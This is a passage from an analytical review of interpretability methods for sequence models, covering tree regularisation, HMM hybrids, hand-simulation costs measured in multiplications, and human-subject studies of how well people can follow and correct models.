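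On speech, the hybrid keeps an AUC of 0.929 at a length of 10.1, where the GRU alone would perform close to chance. On ventilation, Wu and colleagues report that the hybrid needs a length of 28 for an AUC of 0.88 and the GRU needs 60, but both lengths are totals for all five sepsis outcomes. The hybrid's HIV results are less trustworthy. Five of its scores for low CD4 counts match its ventilation scores in the sepsis table to four decimal places, so someone probably copied them by mistake.

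The short path through the tree also leaves out the HMM's computation. The sepsis hybrid has 50 states, so carrying the belief forward by one hour takes 2,500 multiplications before a person reaches the tree. The hybrid's readable tables and short tree make it more interpretable than a GRU of the same size, but a person can't simulate it by following the tree alone. The reported fidelities are for GRUs without an HMM.

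### What readers found in the trees

An intensive-care doctor reviewed the sepsis trees for Wu and colleagues. He found it sensible that the ventilation tree tests breathing rate, oxygen and carbon dioxide. The tree for death in hospital puzzled him because it assigned a high risk to some young patients without organ failure and a low risk to others with organ failure. This led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data.

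A simpler explanation is that the labels are reversed. In the tree for the maximum vasopressor dose printed by Wu and colleagues (2021), 99% of all hours fall in leaves labelled "on". Only patients with low blood pressure, acidic blood, reduced consciousness and many white blood cells are labelled "off", though they are the most likely to need the drug. Swapping "on" and "off" makes all four printed sepsis trees medically plausible, and young patients without organ failure are then predicted to survive. If the doctor saw the same labels, a labelling error explains what puzzled him. Nobody could have spotted that error in the GRU's 41,400 weights, which is a fair argument for small trees.

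Wu and colleagues also claim that strong regularisation gives stable trees. In ten training runs on the synthetic task, seven produced the tree shown above, and they describe the other three as closely similar. That is true of two, which begin the same way and add tests of noise features. The third never tests x[0]. It answers yes only if x[12] and x[13], which are pure noise, are on and x[1] and x[3] are off. One run in ten therefore produced a network whose answers are almost unrelated to the task. A reader would notice this in the tree if they knew which features were noise.

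### One tree for each group of patients

A single small tree may be unable to imitate a good network everywhere. In *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) use a separate tree for each region that experts define in advance, such as the patients in one hospital unit. Doctors already think in such groups, so they know which tree to use.

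Penalising the sum of the regions' path lengths would let training reduce one region to a constant answer while another stayed complicated. Penalising only the longest tree avoids this, but in tests the trees for two regions alternately grew and shrank, and training took about nine times as many epochs. The final method uses a function called sparsemax to spread the penalty over the few longest trees. For path lengths of 5, 4.6 and 2, it gives the regions weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, so the simplest region is not penalised.

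On a synthetic task with five regions, this raised accuracy from 84.5% with a single-tree penalty to 93.1%, while the average path length within a region rose from 6.3 to 8.2. On six real data sets, fidelity was between 88% and 91%.

In the same paper, Wu and colleagues reported that the original method of tree regularisation was unreliable. Even a single surrogate was very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and repeated runs often ended in different solutions. They stabilised the method by fitting trees without random choices, pruning more strictly and creating extra training examples for the surrogate from mixtures of recent weight vectors. The mixtures reduced the surrogate's mean squared error from 0.069 to 0.015, but they also slowed the procedure. Creating the examples and retraining five surrogates took about 46 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for an ordinary epoch.

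The regional experiments use feed-forward networks, which have no memory for a tree to miss. For recurrent networks, defining regions by a patient's history could partly make up for the tree's lack of memory. Wu and colleagues mention that doctors might reason differently about patients who have just come out of surgery. A tree for that group would in effect include one fact about the past, chosen by a person. The 2021 version extends tree regularisation to images, using trees that test sections of a picture because tests on single pixels would mean nothing to a reader.

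An HIV specialist compared two trees for a high-risk group, one from a regionally regularised network and one fitted directly to the patients' data. He preferred the network's tree because its tests captured more genetic information about the virus, which helped him reason about drug resistance. This comparison matters most for the method, but it involved only one doctor and one pair of trees.

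## How much work it takes a person to follow each model

The HIV specialist could reason with a small tree because following a patient through it takes only a few yes-or-no tests. Most other designs require calculations instead, and some require many thousands of times as much arithmetic as others.

### Counting multiplications

Suppose a person has the trained weights on paper, a calculator and a table of functions such as tanh. Each multiplication takes ten seconds, including writing down the result, and additions take no time. The person skips weights that are zero and calculates a product only once even if the model uses it twice, but doesn't skip units that are zero on a particular input.

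Updating the belief of a ten-state HMM takes 10 × 10 = 100 multiplications for the transitions and ten for the emission probabilities, or 110 in total. The divisions that make the probabilities add up to 1 can wait until the end of the text. Predicting the next character of Shakespeare then takes another 750 multiplications, 100 to move the belief forward once more and 650 to combine it with the emission probabilities of 65 characters.

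The SISTA-RNN of Wisdom and colleagues requires 86,016 multiplications per image column, or about 11 million for an image of 128 columns. It has three layers, and each signal has 128 values and each input has 32. Every column requires five products of a 128 × 128 matrix with a vector: one brings the previous estimate into layer 1, another brings it into layers 2 and 3, two pass results up between layers, and one produces the output. These products take 5 × 16,384 = 81,920 multiplications, and the 128 × 32 input matrix adds 4,096.

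A reader could save some of this work by skipping zeros. All five large products involve vectors that soft-thresholding has partly set to zero, so if three quarters of their entries were zero, about 24,600 multiplications per column of pixels would be enough. If the columns of D are at right angles and have length 1, the reader can also multiply by the 32 × 128 matrix AD and then by its transpose instead of by S. This lowers the count to about 58,000 without skipping any zeros, which is still a week's work.

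The sparse film-review classifier has four neurons, and its six varying gates have at most 30 weights, each needing one multiplication per word. Updating the cells and their outputs takes another 12 multiplications, so each word takes at most 42, plus ten look-ups in the function table. A 200-word review therefore takes up to 8,400 multiplications, compared with about 44 million for the dense LSTM with 128 neurons.

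The string-closing circuit in a weight-sparse transformer has nine edges. Even if a person used every edge at every token, they would do only 11 multiplications per token, nine for the edges, one for the attention score and one for the weighted average, plus an exponential. This count leaves out the rescaling of the residual channels. The small tree for ventilation needs no multiplications.

| Model | Work per step | Example | Total | Time at ten seconds each |
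|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree for ventilation | 1.8 tests | 15 hours of measurements | 27 tests | 4.5 minutes |
| String-closing circuit | up to 11 | 50 tokens | 550 | 1.5 hours |
| Sparse film-review LSTM | up to 42 | 200 words | 8,400 | 23 hours |
| HMM, 10 states, belief only | 110 | 100 characters | 11,000 | 31 hours |
| SISTA-RNN | 86,016 | 128 columns | 11 million | 3.5 years |

The two models with named parameters take the most work to follow. The weights of the film-review LSTM have no stated meaning, but following one of its steps takes less than half as much work as following a step of the HMM.

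But the examples differ in how much they achieve. The circuit only chooses between two kinds of quotation mark. To predict anything else, a person would have to run more of the transformer, and a model with a million non-zero weights could take up to a million multiplications per token. The tree matches its network's answer in only 90% of cases.

### What recurrence adds

A model with a fixed set of inputs takes one pass to follow, but a recurrent model takes one pass per step, and its last prediction depends on all of them. Wu and colleagues give average sequence lengths of 14 steps for HIV, 15 for sepsis and 614 for speech. Working through a ten-state HMM by hand would take 1,540 multiplications (about four hours) for the average HIV patient and 67,540 (about eight days) for the average spoken sentence. Wu and colleagues' trees use only the current step, so a doctor can check hour 15 without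 going through the first 14 hours.

The person also has to carry the state from step to step without mistakes. Someone who makes one mistake in every 1,000 multiplications has a 90% chance of doing one HMM update correctly, but only about a 1 in 4,500 chance of working through the whole film review without a mistake.

How much a mistake matters depends on the model. In the two-state HMM example, one symbol raised the belief in state 1 from 0.5 to 0.895. If the person had wrongly started from 0.6, the new belief would be 0.919, so one step shrinks an error of 0.1 to 0.024. The two-unit network for quotation marks is far easier to run, but if the person overlooks one quotation mark, every later output is wrong until they overlook another. A low operation count therefore doesn't guarantee that people will get the right answer on a long sequence.

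A person following a transformer has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens, rather than carry a state from one token to the next. A mistake in a key or value can affect every later position that attends to that token.

### Experiments on running models by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people recruited online to run small models by hand. Each person worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network in random order, using worksheets that spelled out every calculation. The models had two to five inputs and a yes-or-no output. Participants then had to say what the output would be if one input changed. They could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for a new one. The analysis covers the 930 people who said they had fully tried and who passed a simple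 addition test.

| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct after the change | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time on each task. If everyone who failed to work out the original answer guessed, about 54% of participants worked it out for the tree, 27% for the regression and 20% for the network. After the change, participants' answers for the network were no better than chance.

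Slack and colleagues' printed worksheet for a two-input network has two layers of three units before the output, which makes 18 multiplications, although their text mentions only one hidden layer. With five inputs, the same layout would need 27 multiplications. Some people took more than 30 minutes over a network, or more than a minute for each one, so ten seconds per multiplication is a very generous assumption.

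Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs for each prediction, including comparisons and memory look-ups. In their example, a path of depth 5 in a tree takes 17 operations and one of depth 10 takes 32. People took longer as the count rose, but accuracy fell clearly only for trees. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations. No tree or regression was that large, so either the number of operations or the type of model could explain the failures. A single update of the ten-state HMM also takes more than 100 operations, with 110 multiplications and 90 additions.

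### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

The number of operations may not be the best measure of difficulty. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied the if-then rules that participants had to follow. The rules described which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to work out a recommendation, check a given one, or decide whether a change in the alien's situation would make that recommendation right or wrong. The six experiments had 150 recruits each, but only 52 to 70 people in each passed the practice questions and stayed in the analysis.

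New concepts slowed people down most. Each added concept, such as a name for a combination of symptoms, took about six seconds, and going from one concept to five added around 20 seconds in total. Each extra line of rules cost about one second, and making the rules longer added around ten seconds overall. Repeating the same condition in several rules made little difference. The effect of length was statistically clear only in the medical version. (The text names the recipe version, but the printed p-values point the other way.)

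People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a combination of conditions each time than when they defined a name for it and reused that name. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that the definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. Naming the states of an HMM may therefore not make it quicker to follow, at least for someone new to it. A doctor who used the same model every day would learn its names, whereas each question in the experiment was about a new alien.

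None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had asked participants to put accuracy before speed, so added difficulty probably slowed them down rather than causing more mistakes. They had also excluded the people most likely to make mistakes. But judging the effect of a changed input was harder than working out a recommendation, and participants made significantly more mistakes on it in most of the experiments. Clinicians who want a simulatable model want it partly so they can judge how a changed input would affect the result.

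### Transparent models and missed mistakes

Even when people can follow a model, they may not notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear model. The model had either two inputs or eight, and participants saw either its predictions alone or its coefficients as well. The predictions were the same in every version, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

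In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the coefficients of the two-input model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they did not follow its good predictions more closely than the other groups did. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see the coefficients were less likely to correct this mistake.

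The transparent model's disadvantage seems to come from showing people too much information. It almost disappeared when a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual. People also corrected the model better when they had made their own estimate before seeing it. In an unplanned analysis of their first two experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that the group that saw all eight coefficients did worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating prices. Eight coefficients are few compared with the 100 transition probabilities of even a small HMM.

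### How far these results apply to sequences

Research on language mostly tests a different skill, which is predicting a model's answer from an explanation of its behaviour. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) collected more than 2,100 responses on text and tabular data. LIME, which estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction, helped people in the tabular task, while representative examples helped them predict the effect of a changed input on both kinds of data. An aid that works for tables may therefore not work for text.

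In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants first classified 20 texts from each of two collections themselves, then used an explanation to predict a classifier's answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies a similar test to language models. People see a model's answer to one question, with or without its explanation, and predict its answer to a related one. How much more accurate they are with the explanation shows how much it helped. Participants in these studies did not have to work through a network's calculations or keep track of a hidden state.

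*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a second model in place of people. It trains this model once with explanations and once without, and takes the difference in accuracy as the gain in simulatability. The paper cites earlier evidence that such scores correlate with human judgments of usefulness. The method may be good enough for comparing explanations, but a computer doesn't tire after 27 multiplications, so it can't measure how much work a person can do.

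The failures in the tabular experiments probably carry over to sequences, since people who struggle with one pass through a network with five inputs will not manage 200 passes through an LSTM. The successes are weaker evidence about sequences. The decision-tree result applies fairly directly to the small trees of Wu and colleagues, which also need one pass at a time, although those trees test real medical quantities and their readers would be doctors. They consider a tree small enough to simulate by hand if its path length is 25 or less, but did not time anyone doing it.

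Sequences could be easier to follow than the experiments suggest, for two reasons, though neither makes up for a factor of several thousand. A recurrent model repeats the same calculation at every step, so people would get faster with practice. The participants were also paid a few dollars for an unfamiliar task, whereas a doctor or engineer may have good reason to spend an hour on one prediction.

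### Does interpretability have to cost accuracy?

The trade-off between accuracy and interpretability varies across sequence models. The SISTA-RNN beat an LSTM on images, while small HMMs fall well behind LSTMs on text.

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, claim that this conflict is an artefact of model design. They call a model interpretable to a reader with limited time and a fixed vocabulary of concepts, such as "round" and "small", if it uses those concepts as the reader does, its output depends only on them, and it combines them in a manageable way, for instance by adding them up with fixed weights.

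They accept that such a model can lose information, because "round" and "small" may not be enough to recognise an apple. They therefore add a second component, the residual, which receives all the information and corrects the errors. Two rules protect the interpretable part. The first, isolation, requires that the residual not influence how that part trains, so switching the residual off leaves the same model that training without it would have produced. The second, consistency, requires that changing a concept have the same effect with and without the residual. If setting "round" to zero lowers the score for "apple" by 0.5 in the interpretable part, it must also lower it by 0.5 in the full model.

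Krakovna and Doshi-Velez's sequential hybrid came close to this design in 2016, but their joint hybrid broke the isolation rule. In the sequential hybrid, the HMM was frozen, and only the weights from its belief to the output were trained together with the LSTM. A given change in the belief shifted the scores by the same amount whatever the LSTM computed.

Barbiero and colleagues tested their design on small language models trained on simple stories, with 623 concepts and 2,000 possible tokens. The model that used concepts alone had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model of similar size. With the residual, their model did best among the interpretable ones, and changing a concept affected its predictions about twice as much as in a model with an unrestricted residual. In the abstract, they write that such models "match" ordinary ones, but in the results section they write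 more cautiously that the models "close most of the perplexity gap".

This evidence does not support the broader claim. When Barbiero and colleagues switch off the residual, perplexity rises back to about the level of the concept-only model, so most of the accuracy comes from the residual, which nobody can read. The full model also no longer meets their second condition, because its output can change while every concept stays the same. They have usefully shown that an accurate model can contain an interpretable one without making it worse, but a person who reads the interpretable part still doesn't know why the full model predicts so much better.

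The researchers' own analysis of Steerling-8B, a much larger language model built on concepts, suggests that greater accuracy still makes a model harder to follow. Its predictions depend almost entirely on about 500 of its 33,000 labelled concepts, and the researchers admit that even 500 are difficult for a person to inspect. Limiting the model to 16 concepts at a time made its predictions worse.

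The design helps even less with simulation. A transformer has to calculate the concepts before anyone can use them, and scoring one token from 623 concepts then takes up to 623 multiplications. Scoring all 2,000 tokens takes about 1.2 million. Barbiero and colleagues count a linear rule of any length as manageable, although they say elsewhere that no human could make sense of a rule with a thousand conditions.

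### Readable weights against followable steps

The second conflict also doesn't arise in every model. A two-state HMM has readable weights and needs only six multiplications per step. The conflict appears when the model has to store more information. Tracking ten yes-or-no facts in a single HMM takes 1,024 states and about a million multiplications per step. Ten two-state HMMs side by side need 60 multiplications per step, if the facts change independently and each affects a separate part of the input.

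The outcome therefore depends on how far the data split into independent parts. In a related point, Barbiero and colleagues say that weight sparsity restricts how a model computes but not what its components mean.

### Reading one part or grasping the algorithm

A computer can do all this arithmetic, and a person can inspect whichever part they care about. How well this works depends on how the parts interact. In an ordinary recurrent network with 128 units and one input, each unit depends on all the others one step earlier, so following one unit over 100 steps means following all of them, which takes about 1.65 million multiplications. In the lower layer of a ParaRNN, a pair of units depends only on itself and the input, so following it for 100 steps takes 600 multiplications.

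Readable states also make spot checks possible. A computer can print an HMM's belief at every step, and a person who doubts step 80 can check that update with 110 multiplications, starting from the printed belief at step 79. If someone has worked out what the states represent, the person can also judge whether the belief makes sense. The same check on an LSTM would confirm the arithmetic but not show whether the numbers were reasonable.

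A person may also understand the algorithm well enough not to need the weights. Foerster and colleagues' linear bracket counter takes 35 × 35 = 1,225 multiplications per bracket in its original coordinates, but someone who had studied it for an hour could run it correctly on paper by moving a marker up or down one place for each bracket. The algorithm of a ten-state HMM for Shakespeare is also easy to learn, but nobody could run the model without its 750 probabilities, which contain everything specific to the text.

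A person can test this kind of understanding by using it to predict what the model does on new inputs. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted two kinds of mistake in the full model from their account of the bracket circuit. If the sparse film-review classifier does little more than add up the sentiment of the words, a person could do 200 additions instead of 8,400 multiplications.

Most descriptions are only approximately right, and small disagreements accumulate over a sequence. If the ventilation tree agreed with its network 90% of the time and the disagreements were independent, it would match the network at all 15 hours for only about 21% of patients. The disagreements probably cluster in certain patients, which would raise that figure but leave those patients with a description that is often wrong.

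Whether an approximate description is enough depends on what a person needs it for. An engineer looking for a general weakness can learn a lot from one. Slack and colleagues give the example of a defence attorney who wants to check that a client's risk score is correct. A description that holds in nine cases out of ten is not enough for the attorney, who can't tell from it whether it holds for this client.
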